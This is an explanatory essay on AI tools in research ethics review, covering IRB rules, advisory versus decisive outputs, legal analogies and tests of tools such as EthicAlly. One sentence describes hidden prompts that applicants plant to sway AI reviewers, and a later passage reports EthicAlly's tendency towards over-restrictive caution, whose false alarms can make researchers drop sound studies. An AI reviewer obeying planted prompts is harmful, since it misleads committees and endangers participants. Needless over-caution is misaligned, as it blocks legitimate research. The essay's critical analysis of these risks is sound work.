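# Advisory and decisive uses of AI in research ethics review: who is accountable when a tool cannot guarantee approval

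## What is institutional review, and where do AI tools enter it?

In institutional review, a committee with formal power to approve a research proposal examines it before the research begins. When the research involves human participants, that committee is an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States and a research ethics committee (REC) in most other countries. Its members ask what the researchers plan to do to people, what could go wrong, what participants will know when they agree to take part, and who will see their data. The review ends in a determination, a formal decision on the proposal's status, such as approved, changes required, rejected or exempt.

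Researchers use AI tools to draft proposals or check them before submission, and some committee offices have begun to try them on the proposals they receive. Most of these tools are built on a large language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from a large amount of text and writes by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Given a proposal and an instruction, the model can produce a summary, a list of likely problems or a redrafted consent form, but nothing in how it generates text ensures that the content is true.

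The tools advise and the committee decides, at least on paper. How that division works depends on the law about who may decide what.

### What a committee is for and what it can do

Grohmann (2025) recounts in *EthicAlly* that most countries now require review of medical research because experimental subjects were abused in the past. Review can also fail. In *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review*, Hosseini, Eisenman and colleagues (2026) describe the death of Ellen Roche in a trial at Johns Hopkins University. Federal investigators attributed her death partly to an inadequate search of the literature on the study drug's risks, and both the researcher and the IRB took some of the blame.

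In the United States, the governing text is the Common Rule, the first part of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), or 45 CFR 46. It covers research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. Its last major revision, the "2018" version, took general effect in January 2019, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) still treated it as current in April 2026. The rule could change. *Federal Public Policy Briefings* from PRIM&R, a US association for research-ethics professionals, include one on possible revisions to the Common Rule and another, from September 2026, on proposals to reform the IRB system.

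Under the Common Rule, an IRB can approve a study, require changes before approving it, or disapprove it. It must notify the researcher of its decision in writing, and if it disapproves the study, it must give reasons and let the researcher respond. It can also suspend or end its approval if the researchers don't follow its requirements or if participants suffer unexpected serious harm. University officials may block a study that the IRB has approved, but they may not approve a study without the IRB's approval.

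The regulation also lists what the IRB must find before it approves a study. The study must minimise risks to participants, and the remaining risks must be reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge. The selection of participants must be equitable. Researchers must seek and document informed consent unless the rules allow a waiver. Where appropriate, the plan must include adequate provisions to protect privacy and monitor the data for safety. Studies likely to include people who are vulnerable to coercion, such as children or prisoners, need additional safeguards. The board should not consider the long-range effects of applying the findings, such as effects on public policy. Applying these criteria depends mostly on how the board interprets "reasonable", "equitable" and "adequate", and the regulation gives no formula for any of them.

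### One proposal's route through the US system

Suppose a researcher with a federal grant plans to survey hospital nurses to find out whether they make more mistakes after a run of night shifts.

Someone must first decide whether the nurses' survey is human-subjects research. The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". It defines a human subject as a living person about whom the researcher obtains information through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. The survey meets both definitions. If a hospital questioned its own staff only to fix its own rota, that would probably not count as research. The heads of federal agencies have the final say on whether the rule covers an activity, but in practice the institution decides. At Marshall University, for instance,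 each IRB chair and the director of the research integrity office have that authority.

Next comes exemption. Exempt research is human-subjects research that falls wholly within one or more of eight listed categories and so escapes most of the Common Rule's requirements. A survey of adults can qualify in any of three ways:

- the researcher records the answers so that nobody can readily identify the respondents;
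- disclosure of the answers would not reasonably expose respondents to legal liability or damage their finances, job prospects, education or reputation;
- the answers are identifiable, but an IRB has carried out a "limited review" of the protections for privacy and confidentiality.

Nurses who admit to mistakes could lose their jobs if their answers leaked, so the survey can't qualify for exemption in the second way. It would qualify in the first way if it were anonymous. If the researcher wants to keep names so that she can survey the same nurses again in a year, the study needs the limited review.

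The regulation does not specify who at an institution may declare a study exempt. HHS's *Exempt Research Determination*, a question-and-answer page from the US health department's Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), advises against letting researchers decide alone, because they have a conflict of interest, but does not forbid it. The same page, which still cites the rule's older numbering, describes a yes-or-no checklist or web form that a researcher could complete, file and act on before anyone else reads it. OHRP judges such a procedure by whether it leads to correct determinations. In 2015 US regulators proposed a similar federal exemption tool. Many institutions are more cautious. At the University of Virginia, for example, an experienced member of the IRB's staff decides whether a study is exempt, and an IRB member carries out any limited review.

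If the researcher adds a small blood sample to measure stress hormones, the study no longer consists only of a survey and loses that exemption. It may still qualify for expedited review, which is open to studies that are on a list published by the health department and involve no more than minimal risk. Minimal risk means that the likelihood and size of the expected harm or discomfort are no greater than in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. The IRB's chair can do an expedited review alone or designate one or more experienced members to do it. The reviewers apply the board's ordinary criteria and have all of its powers except disapproval, which requires a board meeting. Even a single reviewer can therefore approve the study on behalf of the whole board.

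Finally, suppose the researcher proposes to give half the nurses an experimental drug to help them sleep. This study would go to the full board. An IRB has at least five members, including at least one whose main concerns are scientific, one whose main concerns are nonscientific, and one with no other tie to the institution. A majority of the members must attend the meeting, including a nonscientist, and a majority of those present must vote to approve the study. On a board of ten, at least six must attend, and if only six do, four must vote in favour. Three votes for, two against and one abstention would not be enough, because the majority is based on members present, not votes cast. A member with a conflicting interest may supply information but may not otherwise take part in the review. The minutes must record attendance, the vote, the basis for requiring changes or disapproving the study,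 and a summary of any disputed issue and how the board resolved it.

The board may also invite outside experts to help with matters beyond its competence, but they may not vote. An AI tool would fit most naturally into this role. Hosseini and colleagues know of no case in which a committee has used AI as a voting member, but they want federal rules to exclude it expressly from both the vote and the quorum. They argue that counting an AI towards a quorum would imply that it is a sentient person. The existing rules already seem to leave no room for software as a member, since they require each IRB to keep a list of its members with their earned degrees, experience and any employment by the institution.

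### Other countries and other committees

Outside the United States, the duty to seek review varies by country and field. Grohmann reports that Austria regulates ethical oversight of biomedical research by law and enforces it strictly, but has no such rules for social science. Access to a committee varies between universities and sometimes between departments. Yet journals now routinely ask for evidence of ethics review, and funders often require approval. An Austrian sociologist may therefore need approval that the law doesn't require, without having access to a committee that could grant it. In the UK, the Health Research Authority's *UK REC Policy document* (2026) has a separate annex on when the law requires committee review.

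American institutions have two other kinds of review committee besides the IRB. Institutional biosafety committees review work with engineered genetic material, such as modified microbes, and judge whether a laboratory's containment, training and emergency plans are adequate. They too have at least five members, at least two of whom must come from the surrounding community and be unaffiliated with the institution. Institutional animal care and use committees review research and teaching with animals. They ask whether researchers could replace the animals, use fewer of them, or refine the procedures to cause less suffering. Hosseini and colleagues discuss all three committees together because researchers and staff are adopting the same AI tools for each, but they warn that the risks differ. For example, a biosafety plan that suits one laboratory may be wrong for another with different facilities.

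### Where AI comes in

Cost and workload explain much of the interest in using AI for review. Hosseini and colleagues cite annual IRB budgets of roughly $295,000 to $2.5 million, based on figures from the body that accredits US research-protection programmes. One leading academic centre told them that its board cost about $4.5 million in 2024. In the UK, research ethics committees gave a final opinion on 3,990 studies in 2025, according to the Health Research Authority's *Plan to enable safe, AI-powered innovation in health and social care research* (2026).

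AI tools first enter the process when researchers draft a protocol. One product, the IRB Draft Generator, takes a short description of the research, the hypothesis, the rules for including and excluding participants, and the type of study. According to its developers, whose account nobody has independently validated, it then searches the medical literature and writes a draft protocol. Committees have started to notice such text. The bioethicist Thomas Harter, who chairs an IRB, told Kusterbeck (2025), in *Ethical Controversy Over Researchers — and Soon, IRBs — Using AI Tools*, that some protocols now depart from the format his institution expects, which raises the question of who wrote them. His board concluded that AI had, but it inferred this from style, and its conclusion does not show how common the practice is.

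A researcher can also write the proposal unaided and then use a tool to check it for problems before submitting it. Tools used in either of these ways are researcher-side tools. One example is EthicAlly, which Grohmann built for social scientists at Austria's Ludwig Boltzmann Gesellschaft. The researcher enters a proposal and within about a minute receives a report on the issues a committee is likely to raise.

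After submission, the office that serves the committee can run its own checks. A tool that staff or members use at this stage or later is a committee-side tool. Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh have tested one that uses models from OpenAI and Google to look for common errors in animal-research protocols. Human experts then review every protocol.

Later in the process, a tool can summarise a long submission for the members who must vote on it, or draft a preliminary review. Porsdam Mann and colleagues, whose 2024 proposal both Grohmann and Hosseini and colleagues discuss, would train models on a committee's own past decisions and local policies. Such a system could check submissions for completeness, warn of ethical problems, write a first review and compare the case with earlier ones. It could easily be extended to recommend an outcome. Grohmann rejects any automation of committee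 review, even partial, and confines EthicAlly to the work before submission. Hosseini and colleagues would allow committees some help from AI, but see merit in having the members finish their review first. The AI would then look for issues they missed or for inconsistency with past decisions, so the members would form their view before seeing its output.

The stages also affect one another. If a tool understates a drug's risks in the draft, the committee may rely on that account, because it depends on researchers for accurate information. Hosseini and colleagues add that when models from one company both prepare and review an application, the review may be too favorable. They raise this as a possibility and report no measurements of it.

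### What official guidance covers

Nearly all official guidance with "AI" and "ethics review" in its title is about how a committee should review research that studies or uses AI, rather than how AI might be used to carry out the review. SACHRP's *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022), from the committee that advises the US health secretary on research protections, covers questions such as when people whose data train a model count as human subjects. NHMRC's *Guide for assessing research involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from Australia's health research council, is a guide of the same kind. The University of Michigan's *AI Use in Human Research Studies* expressly excludes the use of AI to develop a protocol. Even "AI reviewer", in Huang's *IRB Review of AI in Medical Research* (2026), a talk for study teams at Emory University,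 means a human expert on AI who advises the IRB.

No US, UK or EU authority appears to have issued binding rules in 2026 on committees' own use of AI. Hosseini and colleagues, publishing in January, found minimal guidance. The US National Institutes of Health issued reminders about AI in June, but according to the University of Maine's summary, these cover applying for grants, managing awards and conducting research. The UK plan, dated May, includes clarifying what the Health Research Authority expects when researchers use AI to write protocols, and preparing committee members to review AI studies. It sets no rule for the committees' own tools, although the authority says in an undated post, *AI and the HRA*, that it needs to consider how it might use AI in its reviewing role.

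The EU comes closest. In May 2026 the European Research Area Forum, which brings together member states and research bodies under the European Commission, released a third version of its non-binding guidelines on generative AI in research. According to *Aligning U.S. IRBs with Emerging EU AI Research Standards* (2026), a commentary for American review boards, the guidelines address researchers, research organisations and funders, but do not list ethics committees. They discourage substantial use of generative AI in evaluating research proposals because its errors and biases could make assessments unfair, and because uploading unpublished work to an outside system could expose it. They also warn funders about hidden prompts, which are invisible instructions that an applicant plants in a document to sway an AI reviewer. These concerns also apply to ethics committees, but committees can choose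 whether to act on them.

For now, committees that want help with their own practice can use voluntary material such as Harvard Catalyst's *Educational Resources*, which cover both how IRBs use AI tools internally and how they review AI studies.

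## What makes an AI output advice and not a ruling?

An AI output is advice, and its use is advisory, if a person or committee treats it as one input to a judgement and could still judge differently. Its use is decisive if the output settles the outcome, either because a rule says it does or because in practice nobody departs from it. The same output can be used either way, so its wording is a poor guide. It helps to ask who holds the legal power to decide (authority), what happens if nobody acts after the output (effect), and whether a person really considers departing from it (weight).

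### Authority, effect and weight

The easiest test to apply is whether the tool has the authority to approve a study. Under the Common Rule, the board must approve any study that needs IRB review, or in expedited review, the chair or a designated member must. Neither software nor the company that sells it has that power, so by this test almost every AI tool in ethics review is advisory.

An output's effect is what it changes on its own. If a tool comments that the consent form for the nurses' survey is hard to read, nothing changes until the researcher edits the form. If the university's submission portal blocks any application with unresolved comments, the same comment keeps the survey from reaching the IRB, even if the university calls the comments guidance.

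Weight is harder to establish, because it depends on what reviewers do before they agree. Suppose an IRB follows a tool's recommendation in 98 cases out of 100. The reviewers may be accepting the recommendations without checking them, or they may be checking each one and finding that the tool is usually right. The agreement rate doesn't show which. To find out, an institution would have to look at the cases in which the tool was wrong, and at whether the reviewers had the time and documents to notice. Hosseini and colleagues argue that humans must always be "the final decider" in research oversight. That rule keeps authority with people, but it doesn't guarantee weight, since people can over-rely on advice they are free to reject.

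The tests can give conflicting results. Authority determines whether an approval is legally valid, but a tool with no authority can still be decisive through its effect or weight. Most of the difficult cases are of this kind.

### From suggested wording to a determination

The roles that a tool can play run from weak to strong. Applied to the nurses' survey, they look like this:

| Role | Example | If nobody acts on the output |
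|---|---|---|
| Suggest wording | The tool redrafts the consent form in plainer language | The old form stands |
| Flag an issue | It notes that a leaked answer could cost a nurse her job | The proposal goes forward unchanged |
| Give a risk score | It rates the survey 4 out of 5 | Nothing happens, unless someone has attached a threshold to the score |
| Recommend an outcome | It proposes "changes required" | The committee still has to decide |
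| Set a default | It marks the survey exempt unless staff object within five days | The survey becomes exempt |
| Issue the determination | It sends the exemption letter | The survey is already exempt |

Judged by its effect, an AI output is a ruling rather than advice when it sets a default, because the outcome takes effect unless someone acts to stop it. A recommendation is advice because nothing happens to the survey until someone acts.

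The weight an output carries in the board's decision doesn't follow the same order. A busy reviewer might paste a tool's suggested wording into the board's written findings without reading it closely, yet think hard about every outcome the tool recommends. A flag names a problem, so the researcher can answer it, for instance by explaining that she will store the nurses' names separately from their answers. A risk score of 4 out of 5 with no explanation gives her nothing specific to address, and a board could easily turn it into a cut-off.

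Grohmann's EthicAlly gives a risk score from 1 to 5 with a short justification. In one test, based on a real submission to Grohmann's own committee, a surgeon wanted to interview patients on the ward where he was the lead consultant. EthicAlly scored the proposal 5, because patients who depend on a doctor for their care may not feel free to refuse him. The model's original instructions defined a 5 as research that "may not be approvable without substantial redesign", but the report called the study "unapprovable in its current form". The concern was a good one, but this wording reads like a determination rather than a risk score.

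On the committee's side, the bioethics researcher Joel Seah describes a similar range in an interview, SPIRIT's *Chat-IRB?*. Seah and colleagues use the name "Chat-IRB" for language models built for ethics review. At the modest end, such a model would screen submissions and write summaries. It could also prompt a board to reconsider, or to give further reasons, when a proposed decision departs from its past ones. Such a prompt is close to a default because it makes disagreeing more work than agreeing, even though it sounds weaker than recommending an outcome. Seah wants boards to remain free to depart from earlier decisions for good reasons, and therefore prefers the term "decision summary" to "precedent". Seah also accepts that human participation in AI-assisted review could shrink to little or nothing.

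Whether an output is advice also depends on the type of review. If the sole reviewer in an expedited review accepts a tool's recommendation to approve a study without checking it, the recommendation is in practice the approval, and that approval is still formally valid. A full board offers more chances for someone to object, but fewer than its size suggests if all ten members have read the same AI summary and none has read the proposal.

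American practice leaves the most room for a decisive tool in determining whether a study is exempt. The checklist with which researchers could declare their own studies exempt is already fully decisive, but its questions are fixed. A language model that answered those questions from the text of a proposal would also have to interpret the proposal, and could misread it in ways that a checklist can't.

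### How a researcher-side tool becomes decisive

A researcher-side tool has no authority under any reading of the rules, but it can become decisive if an institution or a researcher treats its output as a ruling.

Suppose a university tells researchers that its IRB office will accept only proposals in which an AI tool finds no problems. The tool can't approve a study, but it can now stop one. Even an IRB member who reviews a study alone can't do that, since only the full board can disapprove a study. The tool could stop a study without a board meeting, and the researchers might have nobody to reply to.

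Such a rule might still be lawful, because university officials can block even approved research, and a board has not formally disapproved a proposal it never received. In practice, much would depend on whether someone in the IRB office could waive the requirement and how often they did.

Milder arrangements could have much the same result. An office might put proposals with clean reports at the front of the queue. A supervisor might tell a student to come back when the score is below 3. Neither arrangement formally gives the decision to the tool, but a student with a deadline would be unwise to ignore either.

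A researcher can also let the tool decide without any pressure from the institution. If she takes a bad score as a forecast of the committee's decision and drops her project, the score has settled the outcome. Sometimes she will be right to drop it. But the committee never sees the proposal, so it can't correct the tool if the score was wrong, and no rejection is recorded.

The report that gave the surgeon's study a score of 5 also included a remedy, which was to have an independent researcher recruit and interview the patients. Someone who read only the score and the word "unapprovable" might abandon a study that this change could make approvable. A colleague who gave the same verdict could explain it in conversation, whereas EthicAlly produces a single report. Grohmann suggests adding a chat function so that researchers could discuss the report.

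The opposite mistake is to treat a report that flags no problems as permission to begin. A researcher with access to a committee would normally find out that the report isn't permission. An Austrian social scientist without access might not find out, and the tool would be the last check protecting their participants before the research starts.

### Where the law draws the line

Legislators and judges have also had to distinguish advice from rulings in lending, taxation and public administration. Few of their rules apply directly to ethics review, but they show the consequences of drawing that line in different places.

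The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) draws the line between advice and a ruling at decisions "based solely on automated processing". Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to such a decision if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

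The Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case, removed much of the exemption that the article seems to give any tool whose output goes to a human. SCHUFA, a German company, scores how likely people are to meet their payment commitments. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked about the data, SCHUFA gave her her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weighting as trade secrets. It added that it merely supplied information and that its clients made the decisions, which the supplier of almost any advisory tool could also say.

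The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's finding that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was insufficient. It also worried about a gap in protection if the score were treated as only a preparatory step. SCHUFA would owe the woman no explanation, because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not give her one, because it generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

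This is a fairly rough version of the weight test. The court looked at what usually happened after a low score, without asking how carefully individual bank staff had thought about it, and it did not need to know what happened after a high score. An output can therefore be decisive in only one direction. If an ethics committee rejected every proposal that scored 5 and reviewed all the others with care, the reasoning in SCHUFA would suggest that the tool's output was decisive for the proposals that scored 5.

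The SCHUFA judgment is only an analogy for ethics review, because SCHUFA's score predicted how a person would behave, whereas a risk score for a proposal describes a study. A researcher might argue that an automated rejection of her application significantly affects her and that the file contains her personal data, but the judgment doesn't settle whether that would be enough. A tool that rated the researcher's reliability or past performance would be much closer to the case the court decided.

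Article 22 may also change. The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of a larger package (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The next day, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the package was going into negotiations between the EU institutions, so the amendments were still proposals then. The UK amended its own version of the GDPR in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under that Act, a decision counts as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in taking it, which comes close to writing the weight test into law.

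The EU's AI Act instead attaches duties to listed "high-risk" uses. The list that the EU adopted in 2024 includes education, employment and access to essential services, but not research ethics review. The Council has since given final approval to simplifying some of the Act's rules, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported in June.

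In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia faced a more basic question, whether a letter that nobody had meant to send in that form was a decision at all. Joseph Pintarich owed about A$821,000 in tax and A$335,000 in interest, and had asked the tax office to cancel the interest. An official typed some details into a system that produced letters from templates, and did not read the letter before it went out. The letter stated that the tax office would accept A$839,115.43, which it described as including interest. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed money from a bank and paid in full and on time. The tax office later told him that it had issued the letter in error, and cancelled only a very small part of the interest.

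All three appeal judges thought the natural reading of the letter was that the payment would clear the debt, but two of them ruled against Pintarich. They held that a decision to cancel the interest needed both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it, and that no official had reached that conclusion. They accepted that this might seem unfair but thought such a case was unlikely to arise often.

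Justice Kerr dissented, and doubted that such cases would stay rare as officials came to depend more on automated systems. He wrote that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static". He would have asked whether the letter came out of the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would take it for a decision. He also pointed out that some Australian statutes already let a computer program make decisions that stand as an agency's own, so a legislature can give software that authority. The High Court declined to hear a further appeal because it had too little prospect of success, according to the Tax Institute (2018). *Deliberation and automation* used the case to argue for a flexible, modern reading of "decision".

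Pintarich is a ruling about Australian tax law, and the majority accepted that its test might not suit every issue. But a similar case could arise in an IRB office if a staff member picked the wrong template, the software sent an approval letter, and the researcher began recruiting nurses. On the majority's reasoning, she would have no approval, because nobody decided to approve her study. The Common Rule supports the same conclusion. Kerr's approach would let her argue that she had approval, but not if the "approval" came from a researcher-side tool. Kerr gave a tax demand from a dog catcher as an example of something that can't count as even an apparent decision.

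Canada has largely stopped trying to separate advice from decisions. In 2022, the Government of Canada's *DADM 3rd review Phase 1 consultation* stated that the distinction between recommending and making a decision "is not clear" and had caused confusion about what the federal rules covered. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that this includes tools that give an official a score, summary or recommendation before the official makes the final decision. The directive does not cover a check that an applicant has filled in every mandatory field, or a simple age limit set by law.

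Applied to ethics review, this would separate software that checks whether a consent form is attached from software that judges whether participants will understand it. Most of the committee tools that people want would fall under the rules, including those that only write summaries. A tool that a researcher chose to use at home would not fall under them, but it might well if the committee's office required its report, because the report would then be part of how the institution handled the application.

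A system can fall under the directive without a human having to make the decision. Departments must assess a system's likely impact before they use it, and their duties grow with that impact. Before the amendments that the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* recorded in June 2025, the directive allowed decisions without direct human involvement at the lower impact levels and required a human to make the final decision at the higher ones. Setting duties by impact seems more workable than arguing over whether a summary is "really" a decision. The directive binds roughly 97 federal institutions, but universities and hospitals are not federal departments, so for most ethics committees it is only a model.

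### Do a tool's limits matter less if it issues no rulings?

Grohmann accepts that EthicAlly makes mistakes and that some committees may disagree with its whole approach to a subject, but argues that these limits are "less problematic" in a support tool for researchers than in a system for formal decisions. EthicAlly is meant to give the kind of guidance a researcher could get from human advisers at Grohmann's institution, not to rule on the proposal.

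A researcher can ignore bad advice, and a committee will still read her proposal if she submits it. If EthicAlly fails to flag that the nurses could lose their jobs, the IRB may notice. She also has less need for written reasons or a right of appeal when an adviser objects than when a committee does, because she can submit the proposal anyway.

The argument starts from what the tool is for, but the risk depends on how people use it. A second reading by a committee protects participants only if it takes place. Grohmann's committee accepts applications from outside researchers who have no other committee, but growing demand for that committee and its advice service prompted the idea of EthicAlly. The tool is therefore likely to attract some of the people for whom a second reading is hardest to get.

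A committee can catch a problem that the tool missed, but it can't catch a false alarm that led a researcher to abandon a study or to remove a sound but unusual method before submitting. This matters for EthicAlly in particular because Grohmann reports that it tends towards caution about vulnerable groups, and that some reviewers might find it too restrictive.

Grohmann recognises that a tool's suggestions can harm participants even when they are only advice. EthicAlly declines clinical proposals, which removes most of the risk to life, but bad advice could still endanger people in ethnographic work in dangerous places or retraumatise someone through a badly designed interview. Grohmann calls even the less severe harms unacceptable and wants users to be trained before any wide release. Grohmann also concedes that some users may mistake the report for a committee's review, despite the disclaimers.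 The button that produces the report is labelled "Generate Ethics Review", which probably adds to the confusion.

EthicAlly does not issue rulings, which is a good reason to expect less of it on appeals and formal reasons. This is a much weaker reason to accept less accuracy, and it hardly justifies doing so when no committee will read the researcher's proposal.

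## How do the tools work, and how well do they find what a committee would find?

A tool that checks proposals can miss a real problem or report a problem that isn't there. Misses lower its recall, which is the share of real problems it finds, and false alarms lower its precision, which is the share of its reported problems that are real.

Suppose an IRB would raise ten problems with the nurses' survey. A tool reports eight, six of which are on the IRB's list. Its recall is 6 out of 10, or 0.6, and its precision is 6 out of 8, or 0.75. A tool can usually gain recall by giving up precision. If it listed every ethical problem that has ever come up in a survey, it would include all ten of the IRB's problems, but the researcher would have to pick them out from a hundred others.

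Neither number means much until someone decides which problems are real. For a researcher who wants approval, the obvious standard is what her own committee would say. Testers have mostly used standards that are easier to obtain, such as a problem they planted themselves or the opinions of a few experts. A tool that scores well against one of those may not do as well at finding what a committee would find.

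### EthicAlly's prompt and its test

EthicAlly is a web form connected to a commercial AI model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The researcher chooses her field and country, pastes in the proposal, and ticks a box to confirm that she has removed identifying details about participants. The software adds a long set of standing instructions, known as a structured prompt, and sends everything to the model.

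Nearly everything that makes EthicAlly an ethics tool is in the prompt, because Grohmann did not retrain the model. Claude wrote the first version itself. Grohmann asked it to, on the theory that the model was best placed to judge what information it would need. The prompt sets out the parts of the report in order:

- a disclaimer and a short summary;
- a check against research-ethics codes, the standards of the discipline and data-protection law;
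- a list of problems in three grades of priority, with a recommendation for each;
- the risk score;
- comments on any consent forms or interview guides.

Grohmann later added principles to be used only where relevant, such as considering whether participants might prefer recognition to anonymity, so that the tool would not apply drug-trial standards to an ethnography.

The prompt describes each level of the risk score in one line. A 1 means minimal concerns for which standard protections are enough, and a 3 means significant issues that need careful attention. The model must name two or three factors behind its choice, but the prompt gives no formula for calculating the score. The model generates the number as it does the rest of the text, so the same proposal could score 3 on one run and 4 on the next. Grohmann accepts that a model may read the same proposal slightly differently each time,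 but the published test did not measure how much the scores vary.

For that test, another model, ChatGPT-4o, wrote 25 fictional social-science proposals, some of them disguised or combined versions of real ones. Each instruction described a setting and an ethical problem to include. The problems ranged from missing translations of the participant information to covert attempts at conversion therapy, and ChatGPT had instructions to hide the serious ones as a dishonest applicant would. EthicAlly identified the planted problem in 24 of the 25. The exception was a plan to give homeless people incentives to join the labour market, which Grohmann saw as an attempt to impose social norms on them. EthicAlly did not flag a problem, and Grohmann concedes that many human reviewers would not have either.

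That is a recall of 0.96, but it counts only one planted problem per proposal, and the tool's own author judged whether the tool had found it. The test does not measure precision. EthicAlly's report on the surgeon who wanted to interview his own patients lists six problems, of which only the conflict between his two roles was planted. The other five may all be fair points, but nobody counted how many such extra problems a committee would have raised. Grohmann also reports no results for proposals without a planted problem, which would have shown how often the tool flags problems in a sound study.

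The planted problems may also have been easier to find than real ones. A writer told to include a problem has to leave some trace of it in the text, whereas a researcher who has overlooked a problem may not mention it. Grohmann acknowledges that using one AI to test another may leave out some of the errors that people make. One advantage of the method was that the proposals could not have been in Claude's training data.

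Some research-ethics professionals whom Grohmann knew also tried the web version, and all of them liked it. One had taken a position on a case that fellow committee members considered too strict, and EthicAlly supported that position. This reassured the tester, but it also meant that the tool disagreed with most of the committee.

### Tools that universities offer, and custom chatbots

Some IRB offices now provide AI tools for researchers. Appalachian State University launched an "IRB AI Proofreading Tool" in June 2025. The user uploads a draft application and within 15 to 30 seconds receives comments on the draft's clarity and consistency, on the study's risks, recruitment plan and possible conflicts, and on whether the study might qualify for exemption. The tool runs on OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure service. Staff can edit its prompts on the web page without programming, so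 the IRB office can add a check when it notices a common mistake. Because the prompts can change, a test of the tool would hold only for the prompts in use at the time.

The university's announcement includes no such test. It reports that over 80% of the applications submitted each year need edits, so a program that told every applicant to revise, without reading the applications, would be right over 80% of the time. A more useful test would compare the specific edits the tool suggests with those IRB staff later request. The office is well placed to run this test because it sees both the applications and the corrections.

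In *Leveraging AI for Easier IRB Submissions* (2025), Northeastern University's research-protection office offers prompts that researchers can paste into Claude. Three are for drafting plain-language summaries for a consent form, drafting recruitment materials, and finding passages in a consent form that might confuse a lay reader. With the most ambitious, a "pre-review" prompt, the researcher uploads everything she plans to submit and asks Claude to check it against IRB regulations and the university's own policies, for which the prompt supplies web addresses. The prompt also instructs Claude to flag unanswered questions, inconsistencies and anything else that might hold up the review.

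The office warns that the pre-review prompt is especially prone to hallucination (fluent but false output). It doesn't explain why, but simplifying a consent form mostly requires the text the model has been given, whereas checking an application against regulations requires the model to reproduce them from its training or open the right web pages. If it does neither, it can still produce a confident answer. A researcher could reduce this risk by uploading the policies along with the proposal. The office has published no accuracy figures for the prompts, though it asks researchers to report how well they work.

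Anyone can also build a custom version of ChatGPT by giving it instructions and reference files, and many people have built one for IRB applications. Hosseini and colleagues describe a 2024 conference poster in which Kwon and colleagues reviewed 42 of these custom versions. The developers had trained only four specifically for IRB purposes, one of them on a single approved consent form. Only five of the 42 could describe what an IRB does, what kinds of research it usually reviews and what informed consent normally requires.

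Kwon and colleagues tested the products on basic knowledge and did not compare them with expert reviews of real proposals. Failing such a test is a bad sign for a product that offers to help with an IRB application, though passing it would show little. The models behind these products have changed since 2024, so the products might well do better if the test were repeated. Some custom versions offer to review IRB applications as well as draft them, but in January 2026 Hosseini and colleagues still knew of no published study of whether those reviews were valid or reliable.

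### General models against human ethicists

Researchers can get an ethics review from any chatbot, without a special tool. Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan ran some of the earliest tests of this in 2024. In one, four models each identified several ethical issues in seven case studies but missed important ones. Grohmann notes that more specific follow-up questions usually repaired the omissions, though this is less helpful to a researcher who doesn't know what is missing. In another test, three chatbots answered questions about ten IRB scenarios. They suggested improvements and recognised vulnerable participants, but according to Hosseini and colleagues none handled quorum rules consistently, and the testers did not assess the quality of the answers. The models included GPT-3.5 and others of its generation, so these results are now mainly of historical interest.

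Walsh and Mustafaraj (2025) made a closer comparison in *Comparing Human and LLM Ethical Analyses*. They took a real proposal of about 1,700 words, from a research group that one of them leads, to collect YouTube and TikTok videos about "Sephora Kids", children who promote beauty products online. Two trained ethicists reviewed it separately. One had more than ten years' experience in the ethics of clinical trials, and the other was a philosophy professor who had served on ethics committees for more than five years. The free versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then each reviewed it five times under almost the same instructions. Two of the researchers sorted the contents of all twelve reports into distinct issues.

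The two ethicists agreed on only three issues: bias in the data collection, the privacy of individuals, and the vulnerability of the children. All ten AI reports included those three and also discussed whether the researchers could justify not seeking consent, which only one ethicist had raised.

One ethicist listed ten issues and the other five. If the longer list is the standard, the published counts give an average recall of about 0.62 for GPT-4o and 0.56 for Claude. The other ethicist's recall would be 0.3. The models did not necessarily write better reviews, because a short report can't cover a long list, and Hey and colleagues stress that more issues do not make a better review. The result mainly shows that when two qualified people overlap this little, a tool's score depends heavily on whose list the tester uses as the standard.

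Most reports from both models raised data security, which neither ethicist had mentioned. All five GPT-4o reports mentioned bias in the selection of subjects, but none of Claude's did, so a researcher may learn less from running the same model again than from trying a different one.

One of the ethicists asked whether the study involved human subjects, which is the first thing an American IRB office has to settle. None of the ten AI reports included this question. It was not in the instructions, and adding it might well have fixed the omission.

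The university's IRB had approved the proposal as exempt once its staff were satisfied with the precautions. Both models averaged 7.6 ethical issues per report, and every report had between six and nine. Hey and colleagues suspect that this reflects the usual length of a model's answer more than the ethics of the proposal. If they are right, an easy study and a difficult one would both get about eight concerns, and the number would be almost useless for predicting what the committee will decide.

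### Training a model on a committee's past decisions

The tools so far rely on general knowledge of research ethics, whereas a committee also follows local rules and habits. The Chat-IRB proposal, which Porsdam Mann and colleagues published in 2025, would give a model access to those local rules and habits.

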